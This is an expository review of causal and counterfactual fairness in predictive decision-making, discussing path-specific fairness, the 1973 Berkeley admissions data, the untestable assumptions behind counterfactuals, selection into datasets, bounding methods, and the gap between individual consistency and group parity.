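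Disability shows why a general rule is hard to find. Working in a mine can cause disability. A lender that protects only disability could reject every former miner and still satisfy the standard, although this would affect disabled applicants more than others. A lender that had to protect every cause of disability would also have to ignore age, which is one of those causes but which the lender may have good reason to consider.

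Loftus and colleagues discuss a related case, A ← X → Ŷ, in which a factor X causes both the protected attribute and the prediction. Other researchers call the resulting association "spurious" discrimination. Loftus and colleagues do not consider it unfair, and reply that anyone who does should add X to the protected attributes. This clarifies the disagreement but does not resolve it.

The choice of variables also matters, because people can judge only the paths that the graph shows. If a graph of university admissions omits the department each person applied to, the whole effect of sex on admission appears as a single direct arrow. Adding the department may show that much of that effect runs through it.

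### Computing a path-specific counterfactual

Path-specific fairness forbids the influence of A along some causal paths and allows it along others. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, illustrate it with a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score. Race (A) affects educational opportunities (E), which affect both preparation for college (M) and the test score (T). Preparation also affects the score, and the college then makes a decision (D). Race can reach the decision in three ways:

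- A → E → M → T → D, through real preparation
- A → E → T → D, through things like test coaching or cultural bias in the test
- A → D, through direct use of race

An admissions committee might accept the influence that passes through preparation and object to the influence that raises or lowers the score without it. Let Π be the set of forbidden paths, and W the recorded facts on which the committee wants to compare people. Path-specific fairness holds if, for every value a′ of the protected attribute,

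E[D(Π, A, a′) | W] = E[D | W],

where E[ ] is an average and D(Π, A, a′) is the decision that results when A takes the value a′ along the paths in Π and keeps its real value along all others. In words, the share of people admitted at each value of W must stay the same. If Π contains every path and W everything on record, the condition becomes counterfactual fairness, stated for average decisions.

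Some invented equations make the calculation concrete. Let A be 1 for a group with worse schools and 0 for everyone else, and let

E = 5 − 2A + U₁, M = E + U₂, T = M + E + U₃.

The college admits anyone who scores at least 10. One applicant has A = 1, U₁ = 0, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = 0, which gives E = 3, M = 4 and T = 7. To find the path-specific counterfactual for A → E → T → D, we set A to 0, which raises E to 5, but use the new E only in the test score. Preparation is still calculated from the old E and stays at 4, so the score becomes 4 + 5 = 9.

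| | Actual | A changed along A → E → T → D only | A changed along every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities, E | 3 | 5 for the score, 3 for preparation | 5 |
| Preparation, M | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Test score, T | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Decision | reject | reject | admit |

Everyone in this group would score 2 points more without the contested influence and 4 points more without any influence of A. If the committee forbids the contested path and the direct use of race, it can comply by adding 2 points to the group's scores. If it forbids every path, it has to add 4. As with the insurer's X − A, the college has to use group membership to cancel its effect. Choosing between 2 and 4 means judging whether a lower score should count against an applicant who learned less at a worse school. A modeller who left preparation out of the graph could not express that judgment, because a single arrow from opportunities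 to test score would stand for both influences. Some choices of forbidden paths also leave no good remedy. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can force a college to admit everyone with the same probability.

The definition allows any division of the causal paths into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention a committee that wants to allow the direct use of race, as affirmative action, but block the influence of biased tests. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives a hiring example with the opposite pattern, in which sex is allowed to affect the decision through job-relevant characteristics but not directly.

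### Berkeley, 1973

The best-known real case concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the fall of 1973, the university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). Peter Bickel and two colleagues reported in 1975 that the gap disappeared when they compared men and women who had applied to the same department. Women had applied more often than men to departments that were hard to get into.

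DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* lists the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

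Across the six departments, about 45% of men and 30% of women got in. Departments A and B admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants and drew more than half of the men but only 7% of the women. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives each department the same weight for both sexes, which makes the average admission rate 39% for men and 43% for women. (DePaul's list has 835 men in department A, but the Pennsylvania exercise's total of 933 applicants implies 825.)

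The same figures yield two counterfactuals, if sex affects admission only directly and through choice of department, and nothing else confounds the comparison. If the women had applied to the same departments, but each department had admitted them at its rate for men, about 556 of the 1,835 women would have got in, almost exactly as many as did. On average, then, sex had no direct effect on admission. If the women had also chosen departments as the men did, their admission rate would have risen from about 30% to 45%. Whether Berkeley treated women unfairly therefore depends on whether it is acceptable for sex to affect admission through choice of department.

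Although the direct effect averaged zero, it varied by department. Department A favored women by 20 percentage points, while C and E favored men by 3 and 4. Bhadane and colleagues point out that opposite effects in different departments can average out to zero, so a rule that limits only the average is weaker than one that applies to each department.

Bhadane and colleagues also show that in this setting the basic 2017 definition implies equal overall admission rates for men and women, so Berkeley's admissions fail it. But in the supplement to the 2017 paper, Kusner and colleagues judge the gap acceptable, provided that applicants controlled their choice of department. They write that free will overrides whatever cultural conditions led to the difference, and they propose a "path-dependent" version of their standard that leaves the choice of department as it was. The same gap is therefore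 unfair under the basic definition and acceptable under the variant, and the difference comes entirely from a view about free will.

Others have reached different conclusions about which paths are acceptable. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, simply state that the effect of sex through department choice "is not unfair". Bickel and his colleagues were less comfortable with it, writing that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward more crowded and less well-funded fields. Loftus and colleagues quote this passage and conclude that the outcome can still be called unfair, because applicants had no control over the gender norms they grew up with. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, suggest that society may be to blame for creating the wrong incentives while the university itself did not discriminate.

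That last suggestion is helpful because it separates whether women suffered an injustice from whether the admissions committees committed one. But it probably understates the university's responsibility. Women's choices explain why they applied to crowded departments, but not why those departments had so few places per applicant. A university has some control over that. Someone could accept the arrow from sex to department as free choice and still object to how the university divided its places and money among departments.

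### What the Berkeley data can test

All of this assumes that nothing unrecorded influences both where people apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the 1975 analysis on this point, citing the applicant's state of residence as a possible example. Bhadane and colleagues give technical skill as another example, since it may lead people to apply to a particular department and help them get in.

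An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Half of all men and half of all women are strong in mathematics. Men apply to engineering at the same rate whether or not they are strong, but only strong women apply. The department admits 80% of the strong men, 40% of the weaker men and 60% of the women. Half of the male applicants are strong, so the overall admission rate for men is also 60%. But a strong woman's chance of admission is 60%, compared with 80% for an equally strong man. Comparing the department's overall rates for men and women hides this discrimination because the women who applied are better qualified on average.

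If there is no hidden common cause, the natural way to test for a direct effect of sex on admission is to compare the admission rates of men and women in the same department. If the data show a difference, the process was unfair. Equal rates don't establish that it was fair, because sex could still change individual decisions in ways that cancel out.

With a hidden common cause, this test no longer works. Bhadane and colleagues replace it with an inequality that must hold if sex has no direct effect on admission, however strong the hidden cause. For each department, take the share of all male applicants who applied there and got in, and the same share for women, and keep the larger of the two. Do the same for those who applied there and were turned down. The two numbers must add up to no more than 1:

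max P(department d, admitted | A = a) + max P(department d, rejected | A = a) ≤ 1,

where each maximum is over the two sexes. A violation would show that sex directly affected admission, provided that no hidden factor influences both an applicant's sex and the other variables. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the Berkeley figures, and none violated the inequality. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data.

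The table above shows how little the test could have detected. The largest sum is about 0.32, for department C. Even if that department had admitted every man and rejected every woman, its sum would have been only 0.44, because too small a share of either sex applied there. No other department could have come closer to 1. An unlimited hidden cause can explain almost any pattern of decisions when applicants are spread over several departments, so the result is not evidence in Berkeley's favor. A firmer verdict would need data on applicants' skills or an argument that the hidden cause was weak.

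### How different methods record the judgment

Researchers have proposed several ways to specify which influences are acceptable. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) offer two in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. In the "skeptic" approach, every path from A to the decision is objectionable unless it passes through a resolving variable, meaning one that A influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Department is a resolving variable for someone who accepts the Berkeley choices as free. In the "benevolent" approach, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable the modeller has labelled a proxy, such as a name or the language spoken at home.

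Their linear example shows how much the benevolent approach lets through. Let P be the proxy, N unobserved noise, and X a feature that depends on both A and P:

X = αA + βP + N.

If the model predicts with X − βP, the proxy has no effect on the prediction. But X − βP equals αA + N, so A still influences the prediction through the αA term. Under the benevolent viewpoint this is fine because nobody has declared that path objectionable, while under the skeptic's viewpoint it is discrimination unless someone has declared the path acceptable.

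Nabi and Shpitser ask the modeller to list the disallowed paths and set limits on the influence along them. Their method then finds the probability distribution closest to the real one that satisfies those limits. They call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". An employer may reasonably give a physical fitness test to construction workers but not to accountants, so the same path from sex through the test to hiring can be acceptable for one job and discriminatory for the other. Setting the limits is also a value judgment, and their paper gives no general way to do it.

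Chiappa and Gillam object that this method discards too much information. It averages over every variable that A affects along an unfair path, so a person's own values for those variables don't count in the prediction. In the college example, the applicant's test score would be ignored. They instead estimate each person's background variables and recompute only the affected variables, with the unfair influence removed. The applicant's score of 7 would become 9 and would still carry information about ability and preparation.

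Plečko and Bareinboim connect the choice to the legal idea of "business necessity", which lets an organisation use a variable correlated with a protected attribute if the variable is relevant to its business. The variables that qualify form the business necessity set, and any influence outside it counts as discriminatory. Depending on which variables qualify, the requirement ranges from no direct effect of the protected attribute to no effect at all.

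| Approach | What someone has to declare | A path nobody has considered |
|---|---|---|
| Basic counterfactual fairness | Protected attributes | Forbidden |
| Kilbertus and colleagues, skeptic | Resolving variables | Forbidden |
| Kilbertus and colleagues, benevolent | Proxies | Allowed |
| Nabi and Shpitser | Disallowed paths and a tolerance | Allowed |
| Chiappa and Gillam | Unfair paths | Allowed |
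| Plečko and Bareinboim | Business necessity set | Forbidden |

Real graphs have many paths, and Kilbertus and colleagues describe judging each of them as tedious, so whoever builds the model will probably leave some unexamined. The default in the last column then determines whether that oversight harms the protected group or the organisation.

None of these methods can supply the declarations, and their designers are mostly open about this. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) calls the question of which paths are unfair "out of scope". In *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026), Wasif, Reddy and colleagues train a shared model for organisations, such as a bank and an employer, that hold different records on the same people. Their system flags features that seem to respond to the protected attribute, A, for review. People then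 sort the features into those that A does not affect, permitted mediators (variables that carry an acceptable influence of A) and forbidden proxies. Wasif and colleagues describe their contribution as enforcing a declared policy, "not deciding the policy".

### Whether the causal model adds anything

In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Lily Hu reasonably asks what a path-specific method contributes if people have to decide which paths are unfair before it can run. She argues that we will say we sorted the paths correctly if the results match our views about fair decisions, and will otherwise sort them again until they do. Our judgment about the outcomes therefore comes first, and the causal diagram only restates it. Hu would rather start by asking what outcomes a racially just procedure should produce.

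Hu also argues that people who agree on which paths are unfair still have to decide how to correct for them. Jamal, a Black student at a mostly Black high school, has a grade average of 3.7. Suppose everyone agrees that the effect of race on his grades is unfair and that an employer should remove it. Correcting for the gap between Black and white students at his own school gives his white counterpart a 3.9. Correcting for the national gap, and moving the counterpart to a mostly white school nearby, gives a 3.82. Both gaps are real, so the facts alone do not show which correction is fair to Jamal. Jessica Hullman, in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), concludes from this example that experts have to agree on which populations to compare as well as which paths are fair.

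Defenders can accept most of this. Loftus and colleagues argue that people who adjust for some variables and not others usually already rely on causal assumptions, and that writing the assumptions down exposes them to criticism. For example, the 1975 Berkeley study's comparison within departments made sense only if department choice was a cause of admission and an acceptable one, but the study had no diagram showing this. Once the path is drawn, a critic can object to it specifically, as Kruskal did to the missing common cause.

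This argument seems right as far as it goes, but it depends on the causal graph being public. If a bank keeps its graph confidential, only the bank can see the judgment it made. Readers can still miss a judgment in a published graph if the graph leaves out a variable, as the college example did when preparation was missing.

Hu's charge of circularity is less convincing. People often revise a general principle when it leads to a result they cannot accept, and the principle still constrains their judgments in other cases. Someone who excuses Berkeley because women chose their departments freely has to explain why the same reasoning would not excuse an employer that pays less in occupations women choose more often. The causal model also calculates the size of an unfair effect, which moral judgment cannot do alone. A committee may be sure that biased tests are unfair without knowing whether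 the bias changes scores by 2 points or 20. Hu's example of Jamal's grades shows that this calculation involves further choices, which weakens the defense but does not make the calculation uninformative.

### Whether agreement could settle the choice

Nabi and Shpitser call human intuition the "gold standard" for judging an approach to fairness, and reject approaches that give counterintuitive results. This works for their fitness test example, because most people would probably agree that the test is relevant to hiring construction workers but not accountants, and evidence about the job could settle borderline cases. It works less well when people's intuitions differ.

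Loftus and colleagues cite experiments in which most participants wanted to redistribute to make outcomes fairer, and how they did so depended on how much control people had over their outcomes. This is some evidence that people share the principle that no one should lose out because of things they cannot control. But the experiments were about redistribution, not about which facts a lender or a college may use. The principle also doesn't settle the Berkeley case, because people who accept it can still disagree about how much control a woman in 1973 had over her field of study. The four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness wrote in 2017 that free will overrode cultural conditions, but in 2018 that applicants did not choose "free of outside influences".

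Surveys that asked directly about inputs could show where people agree, but majority support alone would not make a path fair. If most men thought a path acceptable and most women did not, the average opinion would be a poor guide to whether women had a valid complaint. Answers may also depend on how the input is described. "Department choice" sounds more voluntary than "the fields toward which women were steered", although both can describe the same variable.

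A developer who cannot wait for people to agree on which paths are acceptable can still check how much the disagreement affects the model's decisions. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* recommends its methods partly because they let people compare a model's outputs under different restrictions. In the college example, with the pass mark fixed at 10, adding 2 points admits everyone in the disadvantaged group who scored at least 8, and adding 4 admits everyone in that group who scored at least 6. The disagreement about preparation therefore affects the outcome only for those who scored 6 or 7, including the applicant in the table.

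## Proofs that the verdict depends on assumptions data cannot check

The college example gave the equations, so we could calculate what an applicant would have scored in the other group. A real college has only its records, and many sets of equations would fit them, even if everyone agreed on the causal graph and on which paths to forbid. A predictor that is counterfactually fair under one set can be unfair under another.

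### Two worlds that produce the same data

Let a person's group A and a background variable U be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. X records whether the person passes an exam (1) or fails (0). In world one, X = U for everyone. In world two, X = U for people with A = 0, but X = 1 − U for people with A = 1. The predictor outputs X.

| Group, A | Background, U | World one: actual X | World one: X in the other group | World two: actual X | World two: X in the other group |
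|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row describes a quarter of the population. Half of each group passes in both worlds, so the records look the same. Even if researchers could assign A by lottery, they could not tell the worlds apart, because half of each group would still pass. But the predictor is counterfactually fair to everyone in world one, where nobody's result depends on their group, and to no one in world two, where changing a person's group would reverse their result.

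A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated causal assumptions are enough to compute it. The fairness of X is not identifiable here because it depends on two outcomes for each person, one in each group, and only one of them ever happens. Plečko and Bareinboim cite the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that observational data almost never determine the distribution of counterfactuals.

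In world two, a modeller can repair the predictor by reversing X for everyone with A = 1, which recovers U. But if the modeller is wrong and world one is the true one, the predictor was already fair, and the change makes it unfair to everyone. Kusner and colleagues mention a method for approximately satisfying the standard in several competing models at once, but here a predictor can fully satisfy it in both worlds only by giving everyone the same output. This is because world one requires the same output for people with the same X, whatever their group, while world two requires it for people from different groups with opposite values of X.

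The difficulty arises even when nothing cancels. World two may look contrived because the effect of A cancels out exactly across the population. Many causal methods assume faithfulness, which means that such cancellations do not happen, and anyone who accepts this assumption can rule out world two.

### A correlation that nobody can measure

Silva gives an example with continuous scores. Let X₀ and X₁ be the scores that one person would get as a member of group 0 and of group 1. Each follows a normal distribution, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and their correlation is ρ. The means may differ, so the effect of group on scores can be plain to see. The predictor is

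Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A,

the number of standard deviations by which a person's score lies above or below their own group's mean. If A is as good as random, the data reveal both means and both standard deviations. They reveal nothing about ρ, because nobody has a score in both groups.

For someone whose actual prediction is z, the counterfactual prediction in the other group has mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². A person two standard deviations above their group's mean would keep a prediction of 2 if ρ = 1, but their counterfactual prediction would average 1 if ρ = 0.5 and 0 if ρ = 0. The predictor is counterfactually fair only when ρ = 1.

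The equation X = A + U implicitly sets ρ to 1, because the same U appears whichever value A takes. That is why X − A came out as fair in the insurance example. Silva contrasts this equation with one that has a different error term for each value of A, where the terms are imperfectly correlated, and notes that the difference is "undetectable by experiment".

Untestable assumptions can greatly change the counterfactual for one person. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomised trial in which Alice receives dose 4 of a drug and ends with a health score of 5, below the average of 7.8 for that dose. The average for dose 6 is 9.7. If people who do worse than average at one dose also do worse at the other, Alice would have scored 6.9 at dose 6. If the ranking reverses between doses, she would have scored 12.6. Both models fit every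 result of the trial. De Lara notes that models with an additive error term always preserve people's rank, so a modeller who picks one for convenience also assumes that Alice would have scored 6.9.

Stronger assumptions can remove the ambiguity. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that independence between the background variables and the observed causes is not enough, and that existing results add conditions such as monotonicity. In a monotone model, a higher value of the background variable always produces a higher score, in every group. Monotonicity selects world one in the coin example and ρ = 1 in Silva's.

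When applied to fairness, monotonicity implies that a girl who ranks above 80% of girls would, as a boy, have ranked above 80% of boys. This would be false if some schools marked girls down and others did not. A girl from a school that marks girls down would have ranked higher among boys than she does among girls, and a girl from one of the other schools would have ranked lower. An analyst could measure the schools' marking and add it to the model, but other unmeasured differences could still make the assumption false.

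### Three levels of assumption

The 2017 paper's three methods for building a counterfactually fair predictor rely on increasingly strong assumptions. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the methods by predicting first-year law school grades from college grades and entrance test scores, using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The table shows root mean squared error, so lower is better.

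| Level | What the modeller assumes | Inputs for the law-school predictor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which recorded facts A does not affect | None, since race and sex may affect all the scores | No predictor |
| 2 | A hidden variable that influences the records, with some randomness | The student's estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| 3 | A fully deterministic equation for each record, such as an additive one | The error terms left after subtracting the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |

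An ordinary model with every input had an error of 0.873, and one without race and sex had 0.894.

The ambiguity does not affect a level 1 predictor, which uses only non-descendants of A, so the modeller needs to know only the direction of the arrows. At level 2, the modeller has to assume that race and sex do not affect "knowledge" and that the model correctly describes how knowledge produces grades. A level 3 predictor relies on the assumption that ρ = 1, meaning that each student's error term would stay the same in the other group. Moving from level 2 to level 3 reduced the prediction error slightly, but the law-school data cannot show whether it made the predictor fairer or less fair to any particular student.

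Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable" because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and they describe whatever is left after testing as conjecture. They want modellers to treat such models as provisional and revise them if, for example, someone measures a previously hidden variable and the results contradict the model.

Their defense is that weaker standards give up too much, since equal averages can hide opposite effects on individuals. An organisation that says its averages hide no such effects is making an untestable claim about individuals. Loftus and colleagues similarly argue that any non-trivial statement about fairness to an individual needs assumptions that connect the actual and counterfactual worlds.

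This is a good reason to state the assumptions openly, but it does not make them more likely to be true. Nor does it settle whether a standard that nobody can check should decide if a lender may use a model. The statistician Philip Dawid called such assumptions metaphysical in 2000. Silva shares Dawid's dislike of unnecessary counterfactuals but thinks that fairness to individuals requires counterfactuals.

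### Hidden common causes

In both examples so far, A behaved as if it had been randomly assigned. When a hidden factor influences both A and the other recorded variables, or is merely correlated with A, even the average effect of A may be impossible to determine from the data.

Suppose members of group 1 score 10 points lower on a test than members of group 0. Discrimination causes 6 points of the gap, and the other 4 come from the regions where their families have long lived, which the records omit. Group is correlated with region but does not cause it. Let X be a person's score and A their group (0 or 1). A modeller who assumes no hidden cause attributes all 10 points to A and predicts with X + 10A. Had a member of group 1 belonged to group 0, their score would have been 6 points higher but they would have lost the 10-point correction, so their prediction would have been 4 points lower.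 The predictor X + 6A would be counterfactually fair, but the modeller cannot discover this from the records, which fit any other division of the 10 points equally well.

Race is especially likely to cause this problem. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, observe that a child's race is associated from birth with the family's education, economic position and neighborhood. They consider the comparison with a randomised trial so far-fetched for race that they restrict their theorems to birth sex.

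### Selection into the data

Although birth sex is close to random in the whole population, the people in a dataset are rarely a random sample of that population. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police who discriminate in choosing whom to stop for drug searches. The resulting records can seem to justify further unequal stops.

Fawkes and colleagues show that selection causes a more specific difficulty for counterfactual fairness. Nearly all the causal fairness models they found assume that the background variables are independent of one another and that nothing in the model causes A or shares a hidden cause with it. Together these assumptions imply a condition called ignorability:

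X(a) ⊥ A for every value a,

where X(a) is what a person's record would be in group a and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". In a randomised trial, the lottery guarantees this condition. In the law-school data, it means that the men who applied would, if born female, have looked just like the women who did apply. Every one of them would still have gone to college and taken the entrance test, and their scores would have had the same distribution as those women's scores. In the 1950s, when many women had poor access to higher education, most of those men would probably never have reached college as women.

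Fawkes and colleagues let S = 1 mark the people who enter the dataset, and assume that ignorability holds in the general population. They prove that a standard model can give the right counterfactuals for the people in the dataset if and only if ignorability also holds among them. This in turn requires, for every record x,

P(S(a) = 1 | x, a) / P(S = 1 | a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | x, a) / P(S = 1 | a′),

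where S(a′) says whether the person would have entered the dataset in group a′. In words, belonging to the other sex may multiply everyone's chance of entering by some factor, but the factor has to be the same for everyone. If being female had deterred weaker students from applying more than stronger ones, the condition would fail. The background variables would then depend on A among the applicants, even though they are independent of it in the population.

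The condition holds for a full census or a random sample. Otherwise, if sex and test scores both influence who applies, it can hold only if the effects balance exactly. Fawkes and colleagues rule out such a balance by assuming faithfulness, the same assumption that excluded world two, and they see no reason to expect one among law-school applicants.

For some datasets the argument does not need faithfulness. If women enter a dataset at half the rate of men, the condition implies that no woman can have more than a 50% chance of entering, because the corresponding man's chance cannot exceed 100%. The Adult dataset, a common benchmark for predicting income, includes everyone in a census who met fixed conditions, such as working more than zero hours and earning over $100 a year. Women entered at about 0.48 times the rate of men, but a woman who met the conditions was certain to enter. No standard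 model can therefore give the right counterfactuals for sex in these data. The result also undermines the path-specific experiments that Nabi and Shpitser, and Chiappa and Gillam, ran on Adult, because their methods rely on the same independence. Even if a dataset passes this check, a standard model of it may still be wrong.

Fawkes and colleagues reject two ways to keep the standard model by changing the question. One is to ask what a woman's record would have been as a man, given that she would still have applied, but nobody knows which applicants would have applied either way. The other is to imagine that her sex changes only at the moment of application, which reduces counterfactual fairness to the paired-input test, as changing only perceived race did. They conclude that predictors built with a standard model often guarantee only demographic parity.

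### The disabled law-school applicant

Fawkes and colleagues also give an example in which selection makes the usual counterfactual look plainly unfair. Suppose a severe disability halves the time a person can study. Someone with this disability who has still finished college, taken the entrance test and done well enough to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without it. A standard model instead assigns this person the counterfactual record of "an average applicant without the disability".

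An invented example shows how this happens. Without the disability, a third of people would score 60, a third 65 and a third 70. The disability lowers the score of anyone who has it by 5 points. Everyone without the disability applies, but only the most able third of those with it manage to. Applicants without the disability then average 65, and every disabled applicant also scores 65. A standard model fitted to the applicants therefore finds no average effect of disability, and estimates that a disabled applicant would have scored 65 without the disability, when the true figure is 70.

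Silva replies that counterfactual fairness can recognise such a candidate. Let X_a be a person's score with the disability and X_a′ their score without it, and let the predictor be a weighted sum of the two with positive weights. Assume that the disability never raises anyone's score. Candidate 1 is disabled, candidate 2 is not, and both actually scored x. Then

X_a′(1) ≥ X_a(1) = x = X_a′(2) ≥ X_a(2),

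so candidate 1's prediction is at least as high as candidate 2's. With equal weights of one half and the true scores from the invented example, the disabled applicant gets (65 + 70)/2 = 67.5. An applicant without the disability who also scored 65 gets (60 + 65)/2 = 62.5.

Silva's argument is correct, but it answers a slightly different objection. Silva has shown that the definition rewards the disabled candidate when the causal model is right, whereas Fawkes and colleagues argued that the usual models, fitted only to people who applied, will generally be wrong. The inequality requires only that one prediction be "at least as high" as the other, so a faulty model that finds no effect of disability and gives both applicants 65 also satisfies it. Silva agrees with Fawkes and colleagues that selection matters a great deal, and thinks they could have gone further, because changes in selection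 also make models less accurate when they move from training data to actual use.

### Reporting a range instead of a verdict

Some researchers respond to these problems by dropping the causal model. In *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, Duong, Li and Xu (2023) train a network to turn each person's record into features that predict the outcome about as well without the protected attribute as with it. The coin example shows why this cannot guarantee counterfactual fairness. If the outcome is a noisy copy of X, adding A does not improve a prediction from X in either world. X therefore meets the aim of the training in both worlds, but in world two it is not counterfactually fair to anyone.

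A more cautious response is to calculate the range of answers the data allow. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, assume a known graph without hidden common causes but make no assumption about the form of the equations. They prove that a counterfactual prediction is unidentifiable exactly when the facts used to describe a person include something that A affects and that affects the prediction. Fairness to individuals usually involves such facts. For these cases, they consider every value the affected variables might have taken in the other group and use the highest and lowest resulting predictions as bounds.

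The bounds allow three verdicts. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a predictor is fair if the whole range of possible effects lies within the tolerance, unfair if the whole range lies outside it on one side, and undetermined otherwise. Wu, Zhang and Wu tested this on simulated data, where they could calculate the true effects. The bounds contained the true effect for all four types of person. For one type they ran from −0.082 to 0.147, so the verdict was "undetermined" even though the true effect, −0.038, was within the tolerance. In the coin example, the bounds are uninformative because someone who passed might have had any probability of passing in the other group, from 0 to 1.

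A developer can also adjust a predictor until the whole range lies within the tolerance, which guarantees approximate fairness but lowers accuracy. On the Adult data, an ordinary logistic regression was right 77.2% of the time, the adjusted version 69.5%, and a predictor that used only non-descendants of sex 66.9%.

Later methods drop some of the assumptions. *PC-Fairness* (2019) extends the bounds to path-specific fairness, and *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects when there are hidden common causes. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim allow for hidden causes and several candidate graphs. They draw many random models that fit the data and report the range of effects across them. They applied the method to the COMPAS risk score and found that African-American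 defendants received higher scores through a spurious effect, meaning one that runs through causes shared by race and the score.

Only the full range is guaranteed to contain the true effect, given enough data. If an analyst discards the most extreme 5% of the sampled models, the narrower range depends partly on how the method draws its random models, because the data give no reason to prefer one model over another that fits equally well. Silva still considers bounds worth pursuing, and they let an auditor see when the evidence is too weak for a verdict.

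### Guarantees from a partly known graph

The level 1 approach avoids the ambiguity about equations but requires knowing what A affects. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) examine how much of this an algorithm can learn from data. Patterns of statistical independence usually narrow the possibilities to a set of graphs that agree on some arrows and disagree on the direction of others. A variable may be a descendant of A in all, some or none of these graphs. A predictor that uses only variables that descend from A in none of the graphs is counterfactually fair whichever graph is true.

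This method also loses accuracy, because it discards every doubtful variable. In simulations with ten variables, the average error was 0.62 for a model that used every variable, 1.07 for one that used all the true non-descendants, and 1.14 for the cautious method. Including the doubtful variables lowered the error to 1.03 but made the predictions slightly unfair.

Zuo and colleagues also prove that if nothing in the graph causes A, which is a natural assumption for sex, every other variable is either definitely a descendant of A or definitely not. In records of 395 mathematics students, the algorithm found only four descendants of sex, including study time and how often students went out. Leaving these out only raised the error from 3.49 to 3.51. With so few students, however, an algorithm can easily miss a weak effect of sex, and the predictor then uses a descendant of sex.

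The guarantee also assumes no hidden common causes and no selection, because the algorithms that learn the graph do not work well otherwise. It therefore does not cover law-school applicants. It also assumes faithfulness. In the coin example, A and X are independent in both worlds, so in world two an algorithm that infers arrows from statistical dependence would miss the arrow from A to X and accept X as a predictor.

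*Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combined the two repairs by computing bounds across every set of descendants that a partly known graph allows. This lets a predictor use some descendants of A, but the bounds are less informative when less of the graph is known. In a simulation with 20 variables, the bounds included zero for three of the four types of person. The true effect for one of those three was 0.211, so an auditor using the bounds could not have distinguished a difference of 21 percentage points from no difference.

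Su and colleagues also report that their method reduced unfairness on the COMPAS data from 0.232 to 0.048, while accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.2%. Measuring unfairness requires the true graph, which nobody knows for COMPAS, so Su and colleagues picked one at random from the graphs their algorithm had found compatible with the data.

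## Proofs about individual consistency and group parity

Counterfactual fairness compares each person with an alternative version of the same person, not one group with another, so a model can satisfy it and still treat the groups differently. In a simple example, a lender accepts every applicant from region R and rejects everyone else. Because of where families settled generations ago, 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 live in R. Group membership does not itself cause anyone to live there, so a person who belonged to the other group would still have the same address and get the same decision.

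Region is therefore not a descendant of the protected attribute A, so the rule is counterfactually fair by the lemma that Kusner and colleagues proved in 2017. Every applicant would get the same decision if they belonged to the other group. Yet the lender accepts 70% of one group and 30% of the other.

Whether the lending rule is counterfactually fair depends on the direction of the arrow between race and region in the causal graph. In an example about policing, Kusner and colleagues assume that segregated housing makes a resident's location depend on race. If race also caused region in the lending case, some applicants would have lived in a different region had they belonged to the other group, and the same rule applied to the same records would be counterfactually unfair.

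Image classifiers can show the same pattern. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, edited photographs of celebrities so that each person appeared to be the other sex, changing features such as facial hair and jawline while trying to leave everything else the same. An ordinary classifier for blond hair gave different answers for the original and edited photographs in 10.26% of pairs, and training on such pairs cut this to 2.53%. But the classifier's violation of equalized odds grew from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points.

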